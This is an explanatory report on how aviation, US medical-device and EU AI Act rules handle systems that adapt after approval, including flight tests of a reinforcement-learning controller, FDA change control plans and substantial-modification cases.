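These roles can overlap. Hatherley and Sparrow imagine clinicians choosing what data to enter so that the system evolves the way they want, much as people try to manage their recommendations on Spotify or Netflix. A doctor who does this has helped set the threshold, perhaps for colleagues who know nothing about it. In a federated system, those colleagues may work at another hospital.

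A patient who returns for robotic surgery after a year may face different risks from the same machine. Hatherley and Sparrow argue that informed consent may require telling patients about the particular copy of the system that will treat them. The hospital can do that only if its staff know the copy's current settings and how it has performed with them.

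## Testing and certifying a controller that changes in flight

Before an airline can use a new flight control computer, its maker has to satisfy an aviation authority, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. According to *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015), a study for NASA by the companies Rockwell Collins and SIFT, current certification is based on the idea that the maker must completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before the system operates. This is difficult for an adaptive controller because some of its behaviour depends on parameter values that arise only in flight.

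For software, most makers follow DO-178B, a 1992 document from the aviation association RTCA, or its 2011 successor, DO-178C. The FAA allows other ways of showing compliance, but nobody has defined any, so according to Jacklin, people generally treat DO-178B's guidance as a requirement. The guidance lists the plans, requirements, tests and records that engineers must produce to show that the finished code meets its requirements, but it doesn't tell them how to design a controller.

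A gain-scheduled controller fits this process well. Suppose its table has one set of gains for each combination of six speeds, five altitudes and three flap settings, or 90 sets in all. Engineers can simulate or fly each set and compare the result with the regulations. One US rule, for example, requires certain short oscillations to be heavily damped, which usually means they become negligible within one swing. The table does not change in service, so the results stay valid for the life of the aircraft. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) leaves gain scheduling out of its analysis because standard methods can already verify it.

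An adaptive controller can set its gains to any value in a continuous range. Testing every combination of five values each for three gains, speed, altitude and weight would take 15,625 simulations, and most of the gain values the controller could reach would still lie between the tested ones.

### Where adaptive software falls short of DO-178B

Jacklin condensed DO-178B into 25 topics and judged 19 of them, such as source code and problem reports, to be no harder for adaptive software than for any other. The table lists the remaining six.

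| Topic | Why it is harder for an adaptive controller |
|---|---|
| Performance requirements | The usual measures of stability assume constant gains |
| Software requirements | Designers often have only a general idea of what the adaptation should achieve |
| Verification plan | No accepted procedure shows that the update rule finds good values fast enough |
| Test cases | The correct parameter values may be unknown, or there may be several |
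| Overall certification plan | No approved adaptive system exists to serve as a model |
| Records of development | Engineers tune by trial and error and rarely record what failed |

Gain margin, a common measure of stability, is the factor by which a loop's gain could rise before the loop becomes unstable. In the one-gain example with a = 0 and a delay of 0.1 seconds, the limit is 15.7, so the margin is 3.9 at a gain of 4 and 1.6 at a gain of 10. A requirement for a margin of at least 2 would be met at the start of a flight but not later, even though the gain stayed inside its envelope of 4 to 10. The designer could lower the cap to 7.8, which would meet the requirement with the gain frozen at any allowed value. But gain margin does not cover the instability that a changing gain can cause.

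Test cases are hard to design because the tester must know the right answer in advance. Suppose a controller adds the readings of two sensors, each multiplied by an adjustable weight, and the sum should be twice the true value. If both sensors always agree, weights of 1 and 1, 0 and 2, or 5 and −3 all give the correct sum. If the second sensor then fails and reads zero, the sum equals the true value with the first pair of weights, zero with the second, and five times the true value with the third. A tester cannot distinguish these settings while both sensors are healthy. Jacklin gives the example of two accelerometers on the same wing.

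Adaptation also complicates redundancy. DO-178B favours two programs that calculate the same answer by different methods, so that a disagreement reveals a fault. But two adaptive programs can reach the same result with different parameter values. In the one-gain example, adaptation rates of 1 and 10 led to final gains of 4.24 and 5.74, and both controllers worked, so comparing them would show a disagreement without any fault.

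A Lyapunov proof covers infinitely many settings at once, but Jacklin doubts that such proofs will be enough for certification. They do not show how quickly the controller adapts, and they depend on a description of the aircraft that could be wrong after damage. Few engineers outside control theory understand them, so an official may give them little weight. Jacklin expects certification to rely on detailed simulation instead, since credit for it is already available under DO-178B. The maker must then prove that the simulation is realistic, and engineers have no common simulation models for comparing adaptive controllers.

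Testing alone could not show the reliability that authorities want, which Jacklin puts at less than one failure in a billion. If that limit is per flight hour, showing it with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 300,000 years. The same is true of ordinary software, but engineers can also reason from its fixed design to its behaviour.

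Jacklin sees two ways to fill the gap. One is to limit what the adaptive controller does, which makes it less useful but easier to test. The other is to measure the controller's condition in flight. NASA did this with the X-38, an experimental spacecraft, by making small movements of the control surfaces and calculating the stability margins from the response. The controller might also qualify for a less demanding safety category if the pilot decides when to switch it on. Jacklin cites the precedent of a non-adaptive autopilot that its makers certified as a pilot's aid. It has a button that levels the wings and can recover an aircraft from 75 degrees of roll.

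### More analysis and less testing

Wilkinson and colleagues, at Honeywell and NASA, took up the problem for the FAA, though their conclusions are not FAA policy. They analysed an example controller that keeps learning in the background but applies its new parameters only when the pilot or a fault detector triggers it. For this controller they set five safety objectives:

| Objective | Main evidence or safeguard |
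|---|---|
| The update rule is stable and converges | Proofs and simulation, with the assumptions and the longest allowed learning time written down |
| It remains so in flight | Limits on parameters and inputs, and monitors that start a recovery if an assumption fails |
| It takes control only when it should | A trigger, combined with a measure of confidence in the learned values |
| Switching it on or off does not jolt the aircraft | A gradual change from one controller to the other |
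| It does not learn from noise | A dead zone, and updates only when the signals are informative |

In their strategy, the maker first builds a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe, with evidence for each claim. It then turns the safety case into precise requirements for the system, such as a verified range for each learned parameter. Finally, it uses DO-178C to show that the code meets those requirements. The order matters because DO-178 takes the requirements as given. In *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems*, Rushby (2008) similarly argues that DO-178B is about correctness rather than safety, and adds that a controller that adapts all the time needs strong evidence, such as a proof that holds for any parameter values it may learn.

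DO-178C helps because its supplements allow credit for mathematical proofs and analysis of models. Wilkinson and colleagues consider DO-178B alone inadequate, since testing cannot cover the learned values without guidance from analysis. They conclude that the regulations themselves need no major change.

Engineers lacked two of the tools they would need to test such a controller. The first was a way to divide the learned values into groups that behave alike. For an alarm that sounds above 100 degrees, one test at 150 stands for every temperature well above the limit, but nobody knew how to draw such boundaries for learned parameters. The second was a measure of how thoroughly the tests had covered the learned values. For ordinary software, engineers check which parts of the code their tests have run. But the update rule θ' = gx² takes one line of code, so a single test runs all of it and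 shows almost nothing about the gains it can reach.

The team also ran out of resources before checking every DO-178C objective, and recommended a later trial on a real system. Their view that existing rules suffice is therefore a reasoned judgement that they have not demonstrated. It is most convincing for a controller that makes small corrections within known limits. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that when a controller's gains must respond to severe damage, it may be impossible to set limits in advance or provide a backup. They suggest L1 adaptive control as a design with proven stability, but Ortega and Panteley's objection that it behaves almost like a fixed controller weakens the reason for using it.

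### Learning to control a business jet

Between November 2022 and December 2023, researchers from the German Aerospace Center and Delft University of Technology flew an adaptive controller on a Cessna Citation II, a twin-engined business jet. They call the flights the world's first demonstration of online reinforcement learning in an automatic flight control system for an aircraft certified under the European rules for large aeroplanes. *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and the first 21 trials.

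The controller had to make the aircraft pitch or roll at a commanded rate. It started each trial with no model of the aircraft and learned in three stages:

1. It moved the control surfaces in a set pattern for about 20 seconds and used recursive least squares to estimate how the aircraft responded.
2. It estimated the future cost of its present way of flying.
3. It chose the control movement that would make this cost as small as possible.

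The cost at each step is

Q × (rate error)² + R × (control deflection)²

and the total that the controller minimizes is

cost-to-go = present cost + γ × next cost-to-go

For pitch, Q was 50 and R was 1, so tracking errors were penalised far more heavily than control movements. The discount factor γ was 0.4, so a cost five steps ahead counted for about 1 per cent of a present one. The controller is a fixed-structure adaptive system because its formulas stayed the same throughout, while the estimated model and the numbers in the cost-to-go changed.

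The estimator ran 1,000 times a second with a forgetting factor of 0.99593 for pitch, so a reading lost half its weight in 0.17 seconds and more than 98 per cent after one second. This allows very fast adaptation but makes the estimates sensitive to noise.

*Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team prepared for the flights. They first ran the controller on a detailed simulation of the Citation, then replaced that version of the controller with the C code that would fly. A search program looked for the combination of errors in the simulated aircraft that gave the worst tracking. For roll, it could change quantities such as aileron effectiveness by up to 10 per cent. The team then tuned Q for that worst case. They also added gain scheduling to the learning controller, making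 Q depend on airspeed and air density through a fixed schedule, because tracking was otherwise worse at low speed.

Ground tests on the aircraft checked the sensors, the direction of the commands and the computer's speed. The team had also planned to run the flight computer with a real-time simulation, but could not connect the two. In the air, they tested the estimator alone, then added the second stage, and let the controller steer only after both had worked.

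Several restrictions kept the flights safe. The controller handled either pitch or roll, never both, and followed automatic commands instead of a pilot's. Speeds stayed between 91 and 106 metres per second. Engineers watched a live comparison of the predicted and measured motion and could disengage the controller from a laptop. They reset all its parameters after each trial.

| Flights | Trials | Marked as failed | What happened in the failed trials |
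|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 8 | 4 | Estimates with the wrong sign (2); the aircraft left level flight before learning finished (2) |
| August 2023 | 13 | 1 | The learning period was too short |
| December 2023 | 15 | 2 | The flaps moved to 40 degrees and back during learning |

The two failures with wrong signs show how an adaptive controller can increase the error it is meant to correct. Suppose one degree of elevator lowers the pitch rate by 2 degrees per second, but the controller estimates that it raises the rate by 2. If the aircraft is pitching 1 degree per second too slowly, the controller moves the elevator half a degree the wrong way, and the error doubles. In flight, the controller had frozen its estimates with the wrong sign, and the aircraft entered an abnormal condition. Konatala and colleagues suggest penalizing estimates with a physically impossible sign. That would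 work like a loose parameter envelope, but it would make the method more dependent on prior knowledge.

In the first ten trials, the controller learned for a set time and then froze its parameters, and five trials failed. After the team switched to continuous learning, 2 of 26 failed. Continuous learning could correct a bad estimate that freezing would have made permanent, but the team had also improved the opening control movements and the timing, so the comparison does not show how much continuous learning helped. Some successful trials were far from smooth, including the first, which the team marked as a success even though the response oscillated.

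The December flights tested the change from one condition to another. The controller passed both trials in which the flaps were already at 40 degrees when learning began, with slight oscillation. It also worked when the flaps moved to 15 degrees and back during learning, or when the landing gear was lowered and raised. It failed both trials in which the flaps went on to 40 degrees during learning. The controller could therefore handle each flap setting but could fail while the flaps moved between them, which tests at fixed conditions would have missed. Konatala and colleagues count the requirement for adapting to new configurations as validated, which is too generous given those two failures.

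They also list 15 design requirements and mark four as untested: rejection of turbulence and wind, fault tolerance, handling qualities, and the overshoot and speed of the response. Lowering the flaps changes how an aircraft flies, but pilots do it on every landing and expect the change. No trial included an engine failure or a jammed control surface, so the flights are not evidence that such a controller could rescue a damaged aircraft. The team also added a small continuous wave to the control commands to give the estimator useful data. Xargay and colleagues reject such test signals for reliable flight control.

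### Learned AI and learning AI

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes learned AI from learning AI. Learned AI gets its abilities from data during development and then stays fixed, while learning AI continues to adapt during operation. For learned AI, the roadmap mentions a recent standard for collision-avoidance systems whose risk models came from machine learning. The FAA wants different assurance methods for the two types, and those for learning AI must address the learning itself.

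The roadmap keeps both kinds within the existing aviation rules as far as those rules are adequate, and proposes starting with lower-risk uses. It also says that software cannot be responsible for anything. The designer and the maintainer are accountable unless the law says otherwise, and this would include a gain that nobody chose. The roadmap covers learned AI in more detail, with a section on its certification in aircraft.

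The distinction is useful for telling whether the designer still controls the algorithm directly, but it doesn't show how much the algorithm can change. Rushby's *Certifying for the Unexpected* describes a range of adaptive systems, from those that tune parameters within a fixed model to those that learn without any model. A controller that adjusts one bounded gain and a network that rewrites a billion weights both count as learning AI, although an engineer could prove far more about the first. The early Citation trials also fall between the two categories. The controller's parameters were fixed by the time of the final tracking task, but they had come from the previous minute of flight, so nobody could have tested them beforehand.

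The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in March 2024. According to Konatala and colleagues, it covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not more autonomous ones such as their controller. EASA has since moved towards formal rules with a proposal, NPA 2025-07, and European and American standards bodies have worked on a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983. These documents will help makers of adaptive controllers only if they cover parameters that change after approval as well as models frozen beforehand.

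Jacklin wrote in 2008 that the FAA had not certified any adaptive flight controller for civilian airspace, and Konatala and colleagues wrote the same in 2024.

### One approval or repeated approvals

Jacklin reports that some developers of airborne software see no need for special rules, because the methods used for ordinary software can satisfy every item in DO-178B. This view has some merit, because an adaptive controller's code does not change in flight and its gains are numbers in memory, like the aircraft's estimated position, which also takes values that nobody has tested individually.

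Jacklin replies that a maker can write a document for each item, but DO-178B gives no way to judge whether the document is good enough. The FAA and the engineers it designates have to decide, and they have no approved adaptive system to compare it with. His objection concerns evidence more than rules, and a first successful approval would partly answer it. Wilkinson and colleagues take a similar position, since they would keep the regulations and change what counts as proof.

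Others argue that approval should expire, as in the *ARC* proposal for robots. Periodically recertifying the parameters would achieve little for a controller like the Citation's. Its estimator forgets within about a second, and the engineers reset everything after each trial, so an inspector checking it once a year would find only the starting values. The evidence for approval needs to cover everything the controller can learn during one flight.

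Repeated checks are more useful for testing the assumptions behind that evidence. In the one-gain example, the envelope of 4 to 10 stops being safe if worn parts or a new sensor double the delay. An inspector could detect this by measuring the delay, without examining the gain.

The case for renewing an approval is stronger when a controller keeps its learned parameters from one flight to the next. Such a controller could come to differ from its copies on other aircraft, as adaptive medical systems can. An inspector would then need to test each aircraft with its current parameters, as well as check that the original assumptions still hold.

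## What medical and European AI rules let a system change by itself

Aviation authorities have yet to certify an adaptive flight controller for civil use, but US medical law and the EU's AI Act already set out how a maker can get permission for a change before it happens. Both laws call such changes predetermined, but they differ in who checks the plan for a change and how much detail it needs.

### The American change plan

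Most medical devices with AI reach the US market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows the FDA that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires more evidence. In either case, a later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally requires another application, so a company that retrains its software every few months could spend much of its time preparing applications.

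In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer can now submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer needs no new application for changes that follow the plan. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their impact. The December 2024 text gives these parts names:

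- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists each planned change and the performance the device should have afterwards.
- **Modification protocol.** This sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed beforehand.
- **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

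The guidance is a set of recommendations, while section 515C is binding. Every planned change must keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA recommends that a plan contain a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application. A device that departs from its plan generally counts as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can go to court to have it seized.

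Section 515C also applies when a competitor claims that its new device is equivalent to one with a change plan. The competitor must compare its device with the version the FDA authorised, before any planned changes. This rule limits bio-creep, the build-up of small losses from one product to the next. A modified version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

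### Retraining a patient alarm

One of the guidance's hypothetical examples is an intensive care alarm. It reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds when it detects that the patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, the false alarm rate must fall significantly, and sensitivity may not drop below the original's by more than a set margin.

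The guidance leaves the numbers blank. Suppose the original sensitivity is 90 per cent and the margin is two percentage points, so the manufacturer must show that the new sensitivity is above 88 per cent. If the retrained alarm detects 895 of 1,000 unstable patients, or 89.5 per cent, its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 87.9 per cent, and the update fails. With the same detection rate in 2,000 patients, this lower limit rises to 88.4 per cent and the update passes. (These are one-sided 95 per cent limits that treat the original figure as exact.) When an update passes both tests, the manufacturer changes the labelling, informs users and releases the update without asking the FDA again.

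In a second version of the example, retraining improves neither sensitivity nor the false alarm rate, but the manufacturer notices that the alarm can now predict instability. The manufacturer must submit a new application before advertising this ability, because the plan included no method for testing predictions. The example does not cover a manufacturer that fails to notice such an ability, or one that notices it but makes no claim about it.

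The comparison in this example is with the original device. For plans in general, FDA asks for tests against both the original and the most recent version, but earlier gains could still be lost gradually. Suppose that five updates raise a model's accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent, and that no update may be more than one point worse than either baseline. The next six updates could each lose a point and still pass, taking accuracy down to 89 per cent. In an appendix to the guidance, FDA asks more broadly how the manufacturer will compare an update with "previously validated versions". A plan that compared each update with all of them would prevent this gradual decline.

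### Automatic updates and local versions

The guidance covers both changes that software makes automatically, which the FDA also calls continuous learning, and changes that involve a human step. A plan has to state which kind it contains. The FDA says it will consider plans for automatic changes but regards them as more complex, and advises manufacturers to discuss them with its reviewers before applying. It suggests that clear "boundaries or guardrails" on the range of automatic updates would help its review, but doesn't specify what those boundaries should be.

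A plan should also state how often the device is expected to change. Devices range from those that change once a year or less, which the guidance describes as primarily locked, to those that adapt continuously to new data. Continuous adaptation is hard to fit into the rest of the guidance because the protocol requires the manufacturer to test changes on data kept apart from training, and a change that fails must not go into use. A device that changes after every patient would need such a test after every patient, unless the manufacturer persuaded the FDA to accept evidence about the update rule and its limits in place of a test of each new setting.

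Some updates go to every device, while others differ between hospitals or patients. For local changes, the plan should specify the local conditions that justify them, and the labelling should describe the version in use at each site. In another example, software recommends ventilator settings, and the manufacturer retrains it for particular sites and for a group of patients on whom it previously had too little data. Only those sites receive the update. In a variant, the manufacturer has to use a different standard for deciding which settings were right, so it cannot follow its protocol. It then needs a new application, even though the plan listed the change.

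A single hospital can take a long time to gather enough evidence to check a local update. If it has 40 unstable patients a month, it would take about 15 months to collect the roughly 600 cases needed to show that an alarm scoring 90 per cent on those cases has a true score above 88 per cent. By then the patients, or the alarm, may have changed. A manufacturer could test the same update rule at many hospitals and combine the results, but this would show only how well the rule usually works. One hospital could still end up with a bad version.

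The appendix has practical questions for these cases too: whether users can opt out of an update, how the manufacturer will detect worse performance in a subgroup of patients, and whether it has a plan for returning devices to an earlier version.

### Where insulin pumps fit

In late 2024, an FDA official said that the agency had not authorised any adaptive AI-enabled device. It is unclear whether this is still true. In June 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* put the number of authorised AI-enabled devices at about 1,450, apparently none of them using generative AI. That doesn't show whether any of them are adaptive, because a device can adapt without using generative AI.

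Change plans are still uncommon. Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026) reports research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues in which most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices did not use the plans. *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), a count by the consultancy Innolitics, found plans mentioned in the records of 12 of the 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised between April and June 2026. Neither finding shows how many plans allow automatic updates, and in all six of the guidance's examples the manufacturer carries out the planned change.

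The official's statement seems to conflict with the insulin pumps already on sale, which adjust their doses to the wearer. The most likely explanation is that the FDA treats the adjustment as part of how the pump works. The formula that turns past insulin use into a new baseline rate was in the device when the FDA reviewed it, so a new rate is an output of the authorised device. However, Omnipod's manufacturer sought clearance to change the algorithm and add a lower glucose target.

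The guidance makes the same distinction in an ultrasound example. The device automatically adjusts the imaging system's settings during a scan, which the guidance treats as ordinary operation. Only retraining the model that controls those settings counts as a modification.

This line works well for a pump with a short formula, but it depends on what the manufacturer calls the device. A company could describe a neural network and its training algorithm together as one fixed device whose weights are merely its current state. By the logic applied to the pump, changing the weights would then never be a modification. The guidance rules out this argument for AI by counting automatic changes to an AI model as modifications. But its definition of AI includes any machine-based system that makes predictions or decisions for objectives that people have set, and read literally this could include the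 pump.

### What the AI Act counts as a new system

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Adaptiveness is optional, so a frozen model can be an AI system, and an adaptive controller must still meet the rest of the definition to count as one.

The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include AI in products such as medical devices, if EU law already requires an outside body to assess the product. They also include AI for uses listed in an annex, such as hiring, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider, usually the company that developed it, must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

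Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, gives the definition in Article 3(23). A change made after the system goes on the market is substantial if

- the first conformity assessment did not foresee or plan it, and
- it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

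An unplanned change that affects neither compliance nor purpose therefore needs no new assessment. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that the provider must also have assessed them in advance.

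The documentation must describe the planned changes in detail, explain how the system will keep complying with the Act, and include signed and dated test reports that cover those changes. The instructions for use must also describe the changes for the organisation using the system. Providers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months of logs would often be too little to reconstruct the weights of a system that has been learning for years, unless the provider also stored snapshots.

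Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning. The provider must remove or minimise the risk that "possibly biased outputs" affect the system's later inputs, and must take measures against any loops that remain. For example, a lending system that learns only from the loans it approves creates a feedback loop, which the lender could reduce by approving a few applicants at random.

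This duty does not cover many of the loops researchers have studied. Petrol pricing and coding assistants are not on the list of high-risk uses, and the entry for credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The scope of "biased" is also uncertain. For example, a health insurer's premium can rise with every update because healthy customers leave, even though each forecast correctly describes the customers who remain.

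### Dates and missing guidelines

None of the high-risk requirements applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them.

| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before the new date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could arguably revise its weights every night for years without changing its design. The Act does not specify whether enough learning eventually amounts to a change of design.

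The European Commission is preparing guidelines on substantial modification, but had not yet published them in June 2026, when Daniel Schnurr of the University of Regensburg examined the problem in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). He wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave support or input to the series, though Schnurr alone is responsible for the paper's conclusions. He recommends that routine updates normally not count as substantial, which would suit such companies. He also suggests periodic reviews of whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification, which could add to their work.

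### New weights in a hiring tool

In one case in the CERRE paper, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also used it to choose employees for promotion, fed it attendance records and added video analysis, it would probably be making a substantial modification. In a smaller change, the personnel department uses the vendor's settings page to alter the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off, while the code and training data stay the same. Schnurr leaves open whether this is also a substantial modification.

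Suppose that the score is a weighted average of experience and a skills test, each out of 100, and that the cut-off is 60.

| Applicant | Experience | Skills test | Score with equal weights | Score with 70% weight on experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning to work after years caring for relatives | 40 | 80 | 60 | 52 |
| Continuously employed | 80 | 40 | 60 | 68 |

With equal weights, both applicants reach the shortlist. The department then gives experience 70 per cent of the weight and lowers the cut-off to 55. The first applicant drops out despite the lower cut-off. If female applicants have employment gaps more often than male applicants, women's share of the shortlist will probably fall.

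The purpose is still to rank applicants for the same jobs, so the remaining questions are whether the change affects compliance, for example by making the system less accurate for some groups, and whether the vendor's assessment foresaw it. The settings page suggests that the vendor expected changes, but if it tested only the default settings, it has not assessed the new ones. A careful vendor could restrict the weight on experience to between 40 and 60 per cent, in steps of 5 percentage points, and the cut-off to between 55 and 65, in steps of 1 point. It could then test all 55 combinations on past applicants.

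If the modification is substantial, the retailer becomes the provider and has to carry out a new conformity assessment. For hiring tools, the retailer does this assessment itself, without an outside body. The vendor therefore has an incentive to define the range of planned changes broadly in its first assessment, so that its customers don't need a new one. National authorities can still intervene later.

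If the tool adjusted its own cut-off based on how well new employees did, the rule for learning systems in Article 43(4) would apply, even if the cut-off changed by the same amount as it would by hand. That rule doesn't obviously cover a person changing a setting by hand, so in that case the retailer would have to rely on the general definition. In both cases the result depends on how carefully the vendor described and tested the range.

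### One recalibration, four systems

The paper's hospital case has four AI systems from different vendors, each with its own conformity assessment. System A estimates a patient's risk before an operation. System B uses that estimate when it recommends doses of anaesthetic. On the ward afterwards, System C raises an alert if a patient seems to be getting worse, with a lower threshold for patients A classed as high-risk. System D helps allocate beds, partly based on C's results.

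A's vendor then recalibrates its model on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor declared this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification, but the update can still make C less safe.

Suppose A classes patients with an estimated risk of death of 5 per cent or more as high-risk, and C raises an alert at a deterioration score of 0.3 for these patients and 0.6 for the rest. A used to estimate the risk for one group of elderly patients at 6 per cent and now correctly estimates it at 4 per cent. They move to the low-risk class, so C no longer raises an alert if one of them reaches a score of 0.45 after surgery. C's vendor chose the 0.6 threshold for a low-risk class that did not include these patients. If that class had 800 patients with an average risk of 2 per cent, adding 200 with a risk of 4 per cent raises its average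 to 2.4 per cent.

A has improved and C has not changed, so neither vendor has clearly made a substantial modification. CERRE leaves open how to apply the concept to connected systems and how to divide responsibility between the vendors and the hospital. The American guidance helps somewhat, since manufacturers are asked to consider whether they need to test a device together with others that use its output. But A's vendor may not know which systems a hospital has connected.

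The hospital does know, so it could run past patients' data through the new version of A and the existing version of C, and check whether any alerts disappear before switching over. This is feasible for an update that arrives on a known date. If A adjusted itself every night, the hospital would have to repeat the test every night or get C's vendor to confirm that C works with any estimate A may produce within its approved range.

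### The two permissions compared

| | US change plan | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines the allowed range? | The manufacturer proposes it and the FDA authorises it | The provider. An outside body reviews it for some systems, including high-risk medical devices, but not for hiring or credit scoring |
| What evidence is needed? | A specific list of changes, test methods with pass marks, and an assessment of risks. Each update should pass its tests before use | A detailed description of the changes, the measures that keep the system compliant, and signed test reports |
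| May versions differ between sites? | Yes, if the plan explains what justifies a local change | The exemption has no separate rule for local versions |
| What ends the permission? | A significant change outside the plan, or failure to follow the protocol. The manufacturer then usually needs a new application | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose. Certificates from outside bodies also expire after at most four or five years |
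| Is it in force? | Yes | The high-risk requirements apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |

The American system gives a regulator more control at the start, and its guidance is much more specific about testing, but the system covers only medical devices. The European exemption covers many more kinds of system in one sentence of law, so its strictness will depend heavily on the Commission's guidelines and on how authorities interpret "pre-determined".

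### How far learned weights can be predetermined

Under the CERRE paper's middle reading of Article 43(4), the provider must have anticipated and assessed the changes in performance, and the system must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. A literal reading would require the provider to determine the new weights in advance. That would make the article almost useless for a learning system, because a provider that could do this would not need to learn the weights from data. A very loose reading would let the provider write only that the system "will improve with experience", which would allow almost anything.

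A provider can fix several things in advance, and each leaves something open.

| Fixed in advance | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A range for each parameter | Values that nobody considered | With many weights, a great variety of behaviour |
| The update rule and the kind of data | Other ways of changing the weights | Which weights the new data will produce |
| Minimum performance on set tests | Measured losses beyond the limit | Untested abilities, and which people the errors affect |
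| A limit on newly wrong answers | Many new errors on the test cases | New errors on other cases |

The guidance's examples rely mainly on minimum performance requirements, which restrict changes less than they seem to. If two versions of the patient alarm each detect 900 of the same 1,000 unstable patients, they have the same sensitivity but may miss different people. If their misses don't overlap, the new version gives 200 of the patients a different result, including 100 whom the old version would have detected and the new one misses.

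A manufacturer could add a rule that an update may miss no more than, say, 10 patients whom the authorised version detected. Unlike a limit on all changed answers, this rule would not block an update for detecting many more unstable patients. The FDA guidance includes a similar check, in a question about whether the manufacturer will rerun earlier patients' data on the updated model and tell patients about differences that matter for their care.

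The provider of a hiring tool can specify a range for its cut-off, test the whole range and predict what each setting will do. A provider that updates the weights of a large network can specify the procedure just as exactly, but it can predict the results only for what it tests. If the maker of a medical chatbot updated every weight every few hours, as Cursor does with its coding assistant, it could still write a precise protocol and set strict pass marks. Its description of modifications would be much vaguer, because nobody could list in advance what the chatbot would learn from its users. The maker would probably struggle to meet the FDA's recommendation that changes be few, specific and testable.
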